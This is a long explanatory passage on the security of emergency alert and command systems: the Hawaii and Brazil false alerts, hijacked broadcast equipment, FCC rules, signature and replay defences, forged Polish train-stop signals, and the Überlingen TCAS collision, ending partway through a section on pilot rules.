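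The confirmation prompt added almost no protection because it went to the person who had just made the mistake, used the same words for a test as for a live alert, and did not show him the alert text again. Other agencies commonly keep live alerts and tests in separate programs or behind separate logins, and some software marks the difference with colours or watermarks. These features protect against accidental clicks, but they wouldn't have stopped an officer who believed a missile was coming and would have chosen the live program on purpose.

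After the alert left the agency, most broadcasters and all four nationwide phone companies in Hawaii received and relayed it within seconds. A few stations did not relay it because they had not set their equipment to forward this kind of message automatically. This happened to spare some listeners the false alarm, but McGinnis testified that the problem was being fixed. She was right to treat it as a fault, because the same settings would also have kept those stations from relaying a real missile alert.

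### Thirty-eight minutes to correct it

The agency discovered the mistake at 8:08, when the officer's phone sounded the alert. By 8:10 its director had told the governor and Pacific Command that there was no missile. The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12. Cancelling an alert stops equipment from repeating it, but does not remove it from phones that have already displayed it or send a notice that it was false.

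Agency staff began telephoning county agencies and broadcasters at 8:13. The agency posted its first public denial on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. Governor David Ige shared it four minutes later, and said afterwards that he could not have done so sooner because he did not know his Twitter password. Staff did not meet to discuss sending a correction to phones until 8:27, 19 minutes after the first sign of the error.

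The correction was delayed partly because employees believed they had to contact FEMA before issuing another alert, ABC7 reported. They got through on their second attempt, at 8:30, and everyone on the call agreed on the right category of message in 45 seconds. The agency had a template for a missile alert but not for retracting one. An official then logged in and wrote the correction, which went out at 8:45. Most of the lost time fell before the call and in the 14 minutes it took to write and send the message.

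People wanted evidence from outside the alert system, and so many telephoned the agency that the lines became congested and some calls did not get through. The agency had the answer but could not give it to callers fast enough. From 8:20 people could also check on social media, but they had to know where to look and be able to tell a genuine denial from a rumour, whereas the false alert had reached them without any effort on their part.

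Officials described the public's reaction as widespread panic, but McGinnis's testimony gives no figures to support that description, and "panic" can cover very different behaviour. The alert told people to seek shelter immediately, so someone who ran for a basement was following the instruction, while someone who stood in the street wondering where to go may not have known what shelter meant. The state's own review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), treated the panic as a sign that the state's efforts to prepare the public had had limited success. This is an official's reading, and it implies that the public also lacked a clear idea of what to do in a real attack.

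McGinnis also warned that false alerts could weaken trust in real ones. Surveys suggest that some people distrust alerts even without a false alarm. In one study described by the Congressional Research Service, only 27.4 per cent of participants "mostly" understood which emergencies could lead to a national alert, and 28.7 per cent wanted to opt out of alerts from the president. Participants also found the title "national alert" more trustworthy than "presidential alert". Another study, from 2021, found that partisans were more likely to believe an alert attributed to a leader of their own party. These findings suggest that some people judge an alert partly by whose name is on it, but they don't show how Hawaii's residents would respond to the next warning.

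According to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018), the agency soon required two people to release an alert. It also prepared a correction in advance. Brian Schatz, a senator from Hawaii, argued that a missile warning would be a perfect use of the presidential alert, as the National Alert was then called. That would move the decision away from a state employee at a terminal, but people would be unable to opt out of any future false alert.

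### Zombies and stolen tones

An intruder who controls a station's alert equipment can broadcast a false alert without a government account. In 2013, intruders broke into stations' equipment and transmitted a warning that zombies were attacking. *FCC adopts new cybersecurity rules for EAS and other broadcast equipment*, by REC Networks, a group that represents small stations, quotes the words "zombies rising from the dead". The intruders entered the system downstream of FEMA's gateway, so its authentication couldn't stop them.

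An intruder could take control of an alert encoder by looking up its default password. The FCC's 2026 security order (Federal Register, 2026) cites comments that these passwords are widely available online and have led to several high-profile intrusions. An industry association conceded that many stations had never changed theirs. Second-hand encoders are also a risk, because a machine sold at auction may still contain its previous owner's settings and credentials, which a buyer could use to impersonate a station.

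Most listeners could dismiss the zombie warning as absurd, but later intruders chose more believable subjects. In 2016 attackers used a television station in Utica, New York, to warn of a hazardous material, and on another occasion cable subscribers received a false alert about a "radiological hazard". In 2017 attackers set off the sirens in Dallas by radio, and the sirens gave residents no text that might have revealed the hoax.

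In November 2025, attackers bypassed the alert equipment. A radio station usually sends its programme from the studio to a distant transmitter over a studio-transmitter link. The attackers reconfigured poorly secured link devices, many made by Barix, to play audio from a source they controlled, according to the Michigan Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Follow Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2025). Listeners heard alert tones and obscene language instead of the normal programme, and the FCC also mentions a song with racial slurs. Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts* reports that some stations found out only when listeners complained. Barix had said in 2016 that its devices were secure if owners set them up correctly and used a strong password.

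Media Confidential (2025), a blog about the radio industry, identifies two of the stations as KFNC, a sports station serving Houston, and WRIQ, a public station serving Richmond, Virginia. KFNC was using its backup transmitter site, and WRIQ's equipment had automatically switched to a backup audio source after detecting silence. Stations keep backups so that they can stay on air when something fails, including in a disaster. If these accounts are right, the attackers were able to send false alerts through the backups because the stations had protected them less carefully than the main systems.

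Nothing at the transmitter verified that the audio came from the studio. The older relay system has the same weakness, because stations identify alerts from other stations by their sound, which anyone with a recording can reproduce. Tones that only resemble an alert would startle listeners but would not be relayed. A recording that contains a complete and current code could also trigger equipment at stations that monitor the one broadcasting it, and the FCC acknowledges that some of them could relay the false alert.

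Section 11.45 of the FCC's rules forbids anyone to transmit emergency alert tones, or a recording or imitation of them, except in a real emergency, an authorised test or certain public service announcements. The FCC investigates reports of wilful misuse. The ban can restrain an identifiable broadcaster or advertiser who wants to grab attention, but it is a weak deterrent to an anonymous intruder. It also does not stop a station's equipment from relaying the tones once an intruder has played them.

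### Brazil: two accounts and ten alerts

The June 2026 attack on Brazil's national alert platform reached much further than the radio hijackings because the attacker sent messages from the system officials use to write alerts. At 11:41 p.m. on Friday 19 June, phones in the state of Rio de Janeiro displayed an offensive message unrelated to any emergency. Four minutes later, an alert about "misanthropy" went to Curitiba, in the south. *Documentos indicam que alertas falsos foram emitidos com credenciais do Pará* (Correio Braziliense, 2026) reports that the attacker sent eight more between 1:20 and 1:23 the next morning. Most contained the word "misantropi4", a misspelling of the Portuguese for misanthropy. One, sent to Belo Horizonte, announced an alien attack. The government took the platform offline at about 1:30.

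Brasil 247's *Alertas falsos enviados a milhões de celulares* reports that nine of the ten alerts went out by cell broadcast and one by ordinary text message. The attacker labelled all of them "extreme", the level reserved for dangers that require immediate action, and filed them under floods, tornadoes and landslides. Wolnei Wolff, the national secretary for civil defence, said the alerts affected millions of people in several cities. An unofficial figure of 30 million phones has also circulated.

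The attacker used the credentials of two civil defence officials in Pará, a state in northern Brazil. Both accounts had state-level permissions, but the messages went to São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro, Salvador, Brasília's Federal District and other places far outside Pará. Authentication failed because the platform accepted credentials that someone appears to have misused. The platform also failed at authorisation, since even the officials themselves should not have been able to send alerts outside their state.

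Why the territorial limit failed is unclear. Technicians found signs that the attacker had bypassed a restriction, according to Correio Braziliense. The government document quoted by Brasil 247 refers to evidence that the user operated the platform "sem a devida restrição territorial" (without the proper territorial restriction), which leaves open whether the software had a restriction at all. Bypassing a limit in the software would be a security flaw, but it would be worse if the limit existed only in the officials' job descriptions, because any of the platform's users might then have been able to alert the whole country, by mistake or on purpose.

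Diário do Nordeste's *Acesso indevido a contas da Defesa Civil do Pará disparou alertas* reports, from a ministry document, that no recognised civil defence authority validated the messages before they went out. A reviewer could have seen that a flood warning about misanthropy was false without knowing the weather in Curitiba. Reading the text would not have exposed Hawaii's false alert, which said exactly what a real missile alert would say. Security experts have worried that a more calculating attacker could direct people to an assembly point and then attack them there. A quick check of the wording would not expose that kind of message either.

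The response also shows how hard it is to contain an intrusion without shutting down the system. After the first two alerts, technicians blocked the account responsible but left the platform running. The attacker returned 95 minutes later with a second account from the same agency and sent eight alerts in three minutes. Technicians shut down the platform about seven minutes after the last of these. In hindsight, they should have suspended all of Pará's accounts, or the whole platform, before midnight, but they then knew of only one misused account, and suspending the platform would have left the country without its main means of sending official alerts to phones.

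The false alerts also spread beyond the phone network. In the state of Paraná, Google Maps showed an extreme landslide warning because it drew on data from the same platform. Residents who received the alert and checked the map would have seen what looked like confirmation, and nothing on the screen would have made it obvious that both warnings came from the same source.

The Federal Police opened an investigation into whether the cause was stolen credentials, an operational failure, a technical vulnerability or the involvement of authorised users. In the days after the attack, the government's main hypothesis was hacking. The government later routed the states' requests through one national centre. This would make a stolen state password less useful, because requests have to go through staff at the centre before an alert reaches the public. But an official facing a real flood at night also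 has to wait for the centre to act.

### The security duties of September 2026

In April 2020, August 2022 and November 2025, the FCC asked broadcasters to secure their equipment, but attacks continued into 2026. On 25 June, five days after the last of Brazil's false alerts, the commission adopted binding rules, which took effect on 29 September. The rules apply to alert equipment, studio-transmitter links and any other remotely managed device that carries or inserts content into a station's programme.

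Companies must replace default passwords before using such equipment on air. New passwords must have at least 15 characters, contain no dictionary words and not be used anywhere else, though a company may instead choose another reasonably secure method of authentication. Companies must also replace any password that may have been compromised and install security updates promptly, allowing time for testing. They must put the equipment behind a firewall, or separate it from the public internet in a comparable way, so that only authorised people and devices can manage it remotely.

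The order gives good reasons to think that many stations fell short of this. In a national test in 2023, about 23 per cent of alert devices were running outdated software or were too old to receive regular updates. REC Networks told the FCC that it had found 730 servers on which anyone on the internet could open the login page of one popular alert device, 288 of them over an unencrypted connection. The National Association of Broadcasters wanted the FCC to contact the owners of vulnerable equipment instead of regulating everyone. The FCC replied that it could not identify every vulnerable station among thousands, and that one hijacked station can pass a false alert to others.

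Cable companies' representatives asked the FCC to apply the rules only to alert equipment. The commission was right to refuse, because rules limited to that equipment would not have covered the attacks of November 2025, in which the attackers got in through the link to the transmitter.

The FCC estimates that the new duties will cost up to $26 million a year. It multiplied 25,800 companies and stations by ten hours of work at $65 an hour, then added 7 per cent for inflation and 46 per cent for benefits, which comes to about $1,000 each. The ten-hour figure is the weak point. The FCC had used it in 2022 for a different task, drafting and updating a security plan, and National Public Radio had objected that it was too low by a factor of ten or more. The new duties are lighter than that planning work, and a station that already follows them will spend very little, but one that has to hire someone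 to install a firewall may spend much more.

The case for the benefits is even less rigorous. The FCC calculates that the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented a disruption worth 0.00009 per cent of the US economy. That is a low threshold, but the calculation provides no evidence of how much disruption the rules would prevent. A better argument is that the rules address the exact weaknesses that attackers exploited in 2025.

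The 2022 proposal would have gone much further, requiring every broadcaster and participating phone company to write a plan for managing its cybersecurity risks and certify each year that it was following the plan. The plans were to include multi-factor authentication where applicable, replacing obsolete equipment and wiping old devices before disposal. Broadcasters would also have had to report break-ins to the FCC, and phone companies would have had to take steps to ensure that phones displayed only valid alerts.

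The FCC dropped all of this, mainly because of cost. Small stations often have no technical staff, and broadcasters feared that a company could be penalized just for being attacked. The commission had also counted the hours needed to write a plan but overlooked the expense of carrying it out. It declined to require reports of break-ins because another federal agency was preparing its own reporting rule. These are reasonable grounds for sparing a volunteer-run station a long compliance document, but they are less persuasive for a large phone company, which can afford the work and reaches far more people.

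A 2016 study had identified ways to block or alter genuine phone alerts and to send false ones from a fake phone mast. Nobody had reported a successful attack of these kinds in the United States, so the FCC concluded that voluntary good practice was enough for now. The lack of reported attacks is some evidence of safety, but it may also mean that attackers found it easier to target radio stations that used factory passwords. The new rules will make those stations harder to attack.

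The duties would have made the 2013 and 2025 intrusions harder, but they would not have affected the Hawaii alert or an attack like Brazil's, since both began with an alerting authority's account. FEMA is responsible for that part of the American system, and the FCC treated the gateway as outside the scope of its order. The FCC accepts that its duties are necessary but not enough to keep foreign adversaries from originating false alerts. Its *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), published in the Federal Register, proposes that broadcasters authenticate every alert before transmitting it.

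## How can a receiver tell a genuine command from a forged one?

A station's alert equipment relays messages within seconds, usually before anyone at the station has read them. To reject a forgery, the equipment needs something in the message that only the real originator could have produced. Alerts that arrive over the internet can carry this proof as a digital signature, but alerts that stations pass to one another as sound carry none. The radio signal that stopped trains across Poland in 2023 also carried no proof of its origin.

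### Following one signed alert

Suppose a county emergency manager writes "Evacuate Mill Road by 6 p.m." and presses send. Her software first runs the alert through a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Changing 6 p.m. to 9 p.m. would give a completely different number, and if the hash function is good, nobody knows a practical way to write a second alert that gives the same number.

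The software combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the county holds, to produce the signature sent with the alert. The key is needed because anyone who alters the alert can calculate a new hash. Receivers check the signature with a matching public key, which the county can give to anyone because it can't be used to sign alerts.

Small numbers can illustrate how this works in RSA, a common signature method. In this example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the alert's hash is 4. The county raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The receiver raises 16 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the hash the receiver calculated from the text, so the alert passes. If someone had changed the text so that its hash was 5, the signature would still give 4 and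 the alert would fail. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key, so real systems use a number too large for existing computers to factor, such as the 617-digit number in a 2048-bit key. A powerful enough quantum computer could factor it, and the FCC has asked whether its rules should account for that.

The receiver also has to know that the public key belongs to the county and not to an impostor. A certificate is a file that links a public key to its owner for a limited period. A certificate authority, which is an organisation the receiver already trusts, issues and signs it. FEMA's gateway keeps the public keys of all the agencies that send alerts through it. It also signs each alert it issues, and stations check this signature against FEMA's own certificate, as the FCC explains. A station therefore needs only one certificate to authenticate alerts from more than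 2,000 agencies. But the station relies on FEMA to have checked the county's signature, and anyone who stole FEMA's private key could sign an alert in any county's name.

If someone steals the county's private key, the certificate authority can revoke the county's certificate, which means declaring it void before it expires. The thief's signatures still pass the mathematical check, so revocation works only after word of it reaches the receivers. A gateway that checks for revoked certificates once a day could accept the thief's alerts for most of a day after the county reported the theft.

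### Stopping an old alert from working twice

An attacker can resend a genuine old alert without having to forge a signature. This is called a replay. For example, an exact copy of last month's evacuation order has the same valid signature as the original.

A receiver can reject replayed commands if each command carries a unique number and an expiry time, and the signature covers both. Say the Mill Road alert has the number 4417 and expires at 6 p.m. If an attacker replays it at 3 p.m., the receiver finds 4417 in its list of used numbers and discards the copy. If the attacker waits until the next day, the receiver discards it as expired. The receiver can therefore delete 4417 after 6 p.m., which keeps the list short. An attacker can't edit either field without changing the hash.

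This method depends on the receiver's clock and memory, which can fail even without an attacker. On 5 January 2025, Kansas's emergency management department sent phones an alert set to expire after 24 hours, and some phones displayed it again just after it expired. According to the FCC, networks and phones can measure an alert's age differently, so a phone may delete its record of an alert too early and treat another copy as new. The commission has asked whether phone companies should stop repeating 24-hour alerts five minutes before they expire.

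Phones also show duplicates because companies number alerts differently. A phone that receives an alert on one network and then roams to another may display it twice. One company uses different numbers on each generation of its network, which the FCC identified as a possible source of duplicate alerts during the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. The commission proposes a universal number for each alert, which could be a shortened hash of the long identifier that FEMA's gateway already assigns. The number can't be too short, or two different alerts could share it and a phone would suppress the second as a duplicate.

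Older broadcast alerts are easier to replay because their codes give the day and time but not the year, so a recording could appear current again on the same date a year later. The FCC has suggested a remedy that takes no extra airtime. The sender would include the year when calculating the hash but leave it out of the broadcast, and the receiver would supply the current year when checking. A 2026 alert replayed in 2027 would then fail the check. This method would protect the codes, but an attacker might still be able to replace the spoken message that follows them.

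### Alerts with no signature

Signatures give little protection if a receiver also accepts unsigned messages. The FCC identified this gap in its own rules in June 2026. Stations must reject an internet-delivered alert with an invalid signature, but they may transmit one with no signature, so a forger who can't produce a valid signature would do better to omit it. FEMA signs everything its gateway issues, so the gap matters mainly for alerts that reach stations by another route, such as a state's own alert system.

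The gap dates from 2018, when the FCC first told stations to reject invalid signatures. It decided against requiring a signature on every alert because many state and local agencies were not yet using FEMA's gateway or signing their alerts. That reason is much weaker now that more than 2,000 agencies use the gateway. But in June the FCC was still asking how many of the separate state and local systems can sign alerts, and how long the others would need to add the feature.

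The FCC's proposal would require stations to reject every internet-delivered alert that lacks a valid signature. The commission expects this to be technically straightforward because the equipment must already check any signature that is present. The main danger is that stations would reject real alerts, but in the nationwide test of October 2023, only 23 of 20,682 participants, or about one in 900, reported a problem with the signature.

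This is good evidence that signed alerts get through on an ordinary day. Some participants may have received the test as sound from another station, with no signature to check, so the failure rate among those that did check could be somewhat higher. The test also had a single signer, FEMA, and took place on a date known in advance. It shows little about how often signatures would fail in a hurricane, or whether the equipment would catch a forgery. FEMA ran another nationwide test on 17 November 2026, and stations have until 4 January 2027 to file detailed results, according to EconoTimes' *FCC System Records Nov. 17 EAS Test as Conducted* (2026).

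The FCC had not adopted the proposed signature requirement by late October 2026. When the FCC (2026) approved its password and firewall rules in June, it only sought comment on the signature requirement. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 31 July, and the first round of comments closed a month later. TV Technology's *NAB Urges FCC Flexibility on Software-Based EAS* reports that broadcasters were still lobbying the chairman's office in October over another part of the same package.

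Digital Alert Systems, an equipment maker, and the AWARN Alliance, which promotes alerts over newer television signals, support closing the gap for internet alerts. Broadcasters' associations from across the country were more cautious and asked for "a measured, technically informed process", according to the Massachusetts Broadcasters Association's *MBA, other associations file EAS modernization reply comments with FCC*. The FCC is also considering whether to authenticate alerts that travel as sound, and the associations' caution is easier to justify for those.

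### Eight seconds of extra noise

The tones in the older broadcast alerts carry about 520 bits a second, far less than a late-1990s dial-up modem. Sending a 2,048-bit signature twice, so that a receiver can compare the copies, takes nearly eight seconds. An FCC advisory council put the full delay at 8.6 seconds.

Stations relay these alerts in a chain, and each station would have to check the signature it received and then add its own. If each relay adds 8.6 seconds, three relays add about 26 seconds. The river at Hunt took about two hours to crest in 2025, so that delay would have made almost no difference there, but it could matter a great deal for a tornado already on the ground.

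A shorter signature would reduce the delay. Signatures that use elliptic curves can be as short as 512 bits, so sending one twice would take about two seconds. The FCC has also asked whether a signature could replace part of the attention signal, the harsh two-tone sound that lasts between 8 and 25 seconds. If it could, the alert might take no longer than it does now. But most signatures that would resist a quantum computer are much longer, so they suit such a slow channel poorly.

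Many radios that people already own switch on when they detect the existing codes. Some might not recognise a code with a signature attached, and many are too old to update. The FCC has asked how any change to the codes would affect these radios, because a more secure alert is of little use to someone whose weather radio doesn't switch on.

The National Weather Service originates the vast majority of alerts on radio and television, and it sends many of them unsigned over its own weather radio network. The agency has told the FCC that it hopes to work towards signed messages "in the next few years", as quoted in TV Technology's *AWARN Alliance Urges FCC to Let Broadcasters Tap Full 3.0 Capabilities*. In the meantime, AWARN suggests that stations keep accepting unsigned weather alerts from the weather radio channels they are assigned to monitor. It would give priority to signing national messages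 and orders such as evacuations, according to TV Technology's *AWARN Alliance Addresses 3.0, Authentication, Geotargeting, Symbology In FCC Filing*. This priority is sensible because a false evacuation order could do more harm than most false weather warnings, but an attacker who could no longer forge an evacuation order might forge a tornado warning instead.

### Certificates that expire in a disaster

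For the older system, a receiver would need a certificate for every station or agency that might send it an alert. Certificates typically last a year, so some sender would always be renewing one, and stations would download the new ones over the internet. A station that lost its connection might therefore be unable to verify a genuine alert from a neighbour that had just renewed its certificate.

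Suppose a station depends on three others for alerts, their certificates expire at random times of year, and a hurricane cuts the station's internet connection for two weeks. The chance that at least one certificate will expire during the outage is about 11 per cent. If the station rejects expired certificates, it will then ignore real alerts from that source. Issuing each new certificate a month early would cover an outage of that length, if stations kept signing with the old key until its certificate expired.

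The older system is most valuable in these conditions. Broadcasters point out that in recent disasters radio stations kept carrying alerts while mobile networks were down for weeks (Coats, 2026, *NAB Scoffs At FCC Proposal For Three-Day EAS Fix Deadline*). They have an interest in this argument, but the FCC also decided in June to keep the older system because it gives alerts a second route.

Letting stations accept expired certificates during an outage would keep real alerts moving, but an offline station can't receive word that a certificate has been revoked, so someone with a stolen key could easily deceive it. Longer-lasting certificates have the same drawback, because a stolen key stays usable for longer at any station that hasn't been notified of the theft.

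Signatures would be easier to manage with fewer signers. Sage Alerting Systems, a manufacturer, told the FCC that every station and agency would need its own digital signature for the older system to keep its present capabilities. The commission has asked whether only certain bodies in each state should be able to sign instead, but a disaster might put those few bodies out of action. AWARN suggests a compact authentication record that would survive being relayed. If the originator's proof could pass unchanged through every station, the stations would not need their own keys and the 8.6 seconds would not multiply.

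### The signal that stopped Poland's trains

Over the last weekend of August 2023, unauthorised radio signals stopped trains in several parts of Poland. Polish railways use a "radio-stop" signal, a sequence of tones that activates the emergency brakes of trains tuned to its frequency. According to a Wired article quoted by Superpunch (2023), the system has no encryption or authentication, and equipment that can imitate the signal is cheap. The trains' receivers could not distinguish a forged signal from a real one, and the brakes came on without a driver's decision.

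Wired counted more than 20 trains halted on the Friday and Saturday. By Monday, Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) was reporting that nearly 100 had stopped or run late in at least four regions. On the Tuesday, more signals stopped 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

It is unclear who sent all these signals. Some of the transmissions reportedly included the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin, and a Polish official linked such incidents to a wider Russian effort to destabilise the country. Police arrested two men in the eastern city of Białystok, one of them a serving police officer, and accused them of using the signal three times on the Sunday morning. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system*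 (2023) reports that a leading cybersecurity website said a prank was more likely than sabotage. An anthem is weak evidence of a state operation, because a prankster can play one just as easily. The problem also predates that weekend, as *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes an audit of disruption from unauthorised radio-stop signals between 2020 and 2023.

The stop command lacked authentication because railway engineers generally treat a stopped train as a safe train and want the command to work even when other things have failed. Yaniv Mallet of Cylus, a rail security company, said in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* that the designers had not seen stopping a train as a concern and had not planned for someone doing it deliberately on a large scale. Cylus sells protection against such attacks, but its explanation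 fits the way the system works.

Adding a signature would bring some of the same difficulties as signing the older broadcast alerts. A train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, so a slow check could make it hit an obstacle it would otherwise have stopped short of. Every radio that might need to stop a train would also need a key. If they all shared one key, a single lost radio could compromise the whole network, but if each had its own, the railway would have to keep the keys up to date on trains and in signal boxes across the country. A genuine stop command could also fail because a certificate had expired, which for a single train would usually be worse than a false stop. False stops become a more serious concern when one person can halt dozens of trains repeatedly over several days.

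### Imitation phone masts

Phone alerts have a weakness similar to that of Poland's trains. FEMA's signature lets a phone company authenticate an alert, but phones don't check a signature from the agency that wrote it. A false base station, a transmitter that imitates a phone company's mast, could in principle send a forged alert directly to nearby phones. FEMA's signature would offer no protection because the message would bypass both FEMA and the phone company.

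The FCC had already cited the lack of known attacks as a reason for not regulating this risk. It also noted that nobody who commented on its 2022 proposal supported rules against false base stations. AT&T and CTIA, a wireless trade group, wanted to leave the matter to international standards bodies. ATIS, which develops technical standards for the industry, questioned whether such an attack could realistically work. A few state and local agencies asked for signatures that would protect an alert all the way to the public, but the FCC said they had not adequately explained why the benefits would outweigh the costs.

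Standards bodies aren't making visible progress, which weakens the case for leaving the matter to them. The responsible working group published a study of false base stations in 2023 that listed several possible solutions, and the FCC found no published update since. The commission only encouraged the group to turn its ideas into recommendations that companies could use. Still, a false base station reaches only phones within its range, so it is less dangerous than a stolen government account. Companies also can't fix the problem alone, because phones and networks from many manufacturers would have to check signatures in the same way.

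### Valid signatures on false commands

A signature proves that a message was signed with a particular private key, but not who sent it. If an agency's software signs whatever a logged-in user sends, an intruder with that user's password can get a valid signature without seeing the key. Signing alone would not have stopped Brazil's false alerts, because the platform would have signed them just as it would a real flood warning.

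After a false alert, signatures do let investigators identify the key that signed it and revoke that key's certificate without affecting other agencies' certificates. But someone has to notice the misuse first, and by then the public will probably have received at least one false alert.

Revoking a key does not help when an authorised official makes a mistake, as with Hawaii's missile alert, because the official is entitled to use the key and the signature is genuine.

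## When a machine and a person give opposite orders, which should prevail?

Two genuine, authorised commands can contradict each other, as when an air traffic controller tells an airline crew to descend and a computer in the cockpit tells them to climb. Pilots are now expected to obey the computer, largely because of a collision over southern Germany in 2002 that killed 71 people. But the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX is one of the strongest warnings against trusting a machine too far.

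### From a radio reply to an order to climb

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an aircraft computer that works independently of ground controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, explained how it works in a 2011 booklet. The United States has required TCAS since 1994 on turbine-engined civil aircraft carrying more than 30 passengers. Europe sets the threshold at 19 passengers or 5,700 kilograms, according to a later FAA presentation.

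TCAS transmits a signal called an interrogation. Nearby aircraft reply through their transponders, the radio devices that also respond to ground radar, and most replies include the aircraft's altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and successive replies show how fast the two aircraft are closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives roughly the time left until they are closest. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 6 ÷ 900 × 3,600 = 24 seconds, where 3,600 converts hours to seconds.

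Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS gives a spoken warning, "traffic, traffic", 48 seconds before they would meet, when they are 12 miles apart. The warning prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, but they must not leave their assigned altitude because of it. At 35 seconds, or 8.75 miles, TCAS issues an instruction such as "climb, climb". Pilots call this a resolution advisory, though under the rules it is much more than advice. When the aircraft are 6 miles apart, 11 seconds have passed since the instruction.

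TCAS applies a similar test to altitude, so it doesn't order a climb to avoid an aircraft passing thousands of feet below. It also uses a minimum distance, because an aircraft closing slowly could come dangerously near while the calculated time was still long. The time thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes (40 and 25 seconds between 5,000 and 10,000 feet), since longer ones would produce more needless alerts in crowded airspace.

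The computer chooses a direction by projecting both a climb and a descent and comparing how far apart each would leave the two aircraft. It avoids sending one aircraft through the other's altitude if it can get enough separation otherwise. If both aircraft have TCAS, the first to choose transmits its choice, which restricts the other to the opposite direction. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment, and then the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

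TCAS assumes that the pilot will disconnect the autopilot, start to follow its instruction within five seconds and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. In the head-on example, a pilot who did this would gain about 710 feet before the aircraft were closest, even if the other one stayed level. TCAS aims for 600 feet at that altitude. If the crew discussed the instruction first and started to climb only at 6 miles, they would gain only about 560 feet.

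### Two orders over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots aboard. Both were at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, in airspace that controllers in Zurich managed. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute before the collision from flight recorders, radar and the memory of the Tupolev's collision avoidance system (TCAS).

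Both crews received a traffic warning 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. Before the nearly eight-second transmission ended, the Tupolev's commander, an instructor in the right-hand seat, had told the pilot flying to descend. As that pilot pushed the control column forward, the Tupolev's TCAS announced "climb, climb" and the Boeing's simultaneously announced "descend, descend".

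The Boeing's captain disconnected the autopilot within about two seconds and started down. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out the TCAS command to climb. "He is guiding us down," the commander replied, meaning the controller. "Descend?" the copilot asked. The pilot flying pulled back on the column, which stopped the descent from steepening, but the controller then repeated his order. The crew acknowledged it and kept descending. When TCAS called for a faster climb, eight seconds before the collision, only the copilot commented. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

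The aircraft collided because both descended, the Boeing on instructions from TCAS and the Tupolev on instructions from the controller. Either source could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, and TCAS would have separated them if the Tupolev had climbed.

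After the Tupolev's crew disregarded TCAS, the system made matters worse by instructing the Boeing's crew to descend faster. When they did, the height difference between the aircraft shrank. The software could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if the aircraft had crossed in altitude and were more than 100 feet apart vertically. These two stayed too close in altitude as they descended to meet that condition. The designers had wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less.

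The controller did not know that he was contradicting TCAS, because no automatic link sent its instructions to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported their "TCAS descent" by radio 23 seconds after TCAS instructed them to descend, but he did not hear them. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. A late Airbus on the second frequency was taking up much of his attention. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose own system had warned him more than two minutes before the collision, tried to call Zurich but could not get through.

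The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. The commander seems to have searched the wrong part of the sky. Seeing the Boeing might not have helped, because at night, with no visual reference and a closing speed of about 710 knots, neither crew could have judged the danger by eye until the last few seconds.

### What the rules told the two crews

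The Tupolev's commander could have found support in the rules for either choice. His airline's manual described obeying air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument, and a table in it listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. But another page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS instruction, and this applied to his descent once TCAS told him to climb.

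The international rules were no clearer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction, but the warning was in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures, which pilots were more likely to know, let them use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow a TCAS instruction that conflicted with a controller's clearance, but it also called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the controller took priority.

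The Boeing's crew had clearer guidance and better practice than the Tupolev's. Their manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction, and both pilots had rehearsed the response in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course but had not practised in a simulator, and the airline said they had never encountered a TCAS alert in flight. Even the Boeing crew's training had not covered a controller giving the opposite order.

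The BFU could not establish why the commander chose to descend. He may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, doubted that he was allowed to disobey a controller to follow TCAS, or not known that TCAS would normally give the other aircraft the opposite instruction. The investigators also noted his authority over the rest of the crew. The copilot was right and spoke up, but not assertively enough to make the commander reconsider. As in the obedience experiments, it is hard to distinguish the influence of an order's authority from the awkwardness of challenging the person who has accepted it.

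### Why the computer outranks the controller

Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's order, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The FAA gives US pilots the same guidance. ICAO has since adopted this position, according to Code7700's *Case Study: DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's account of the accident.

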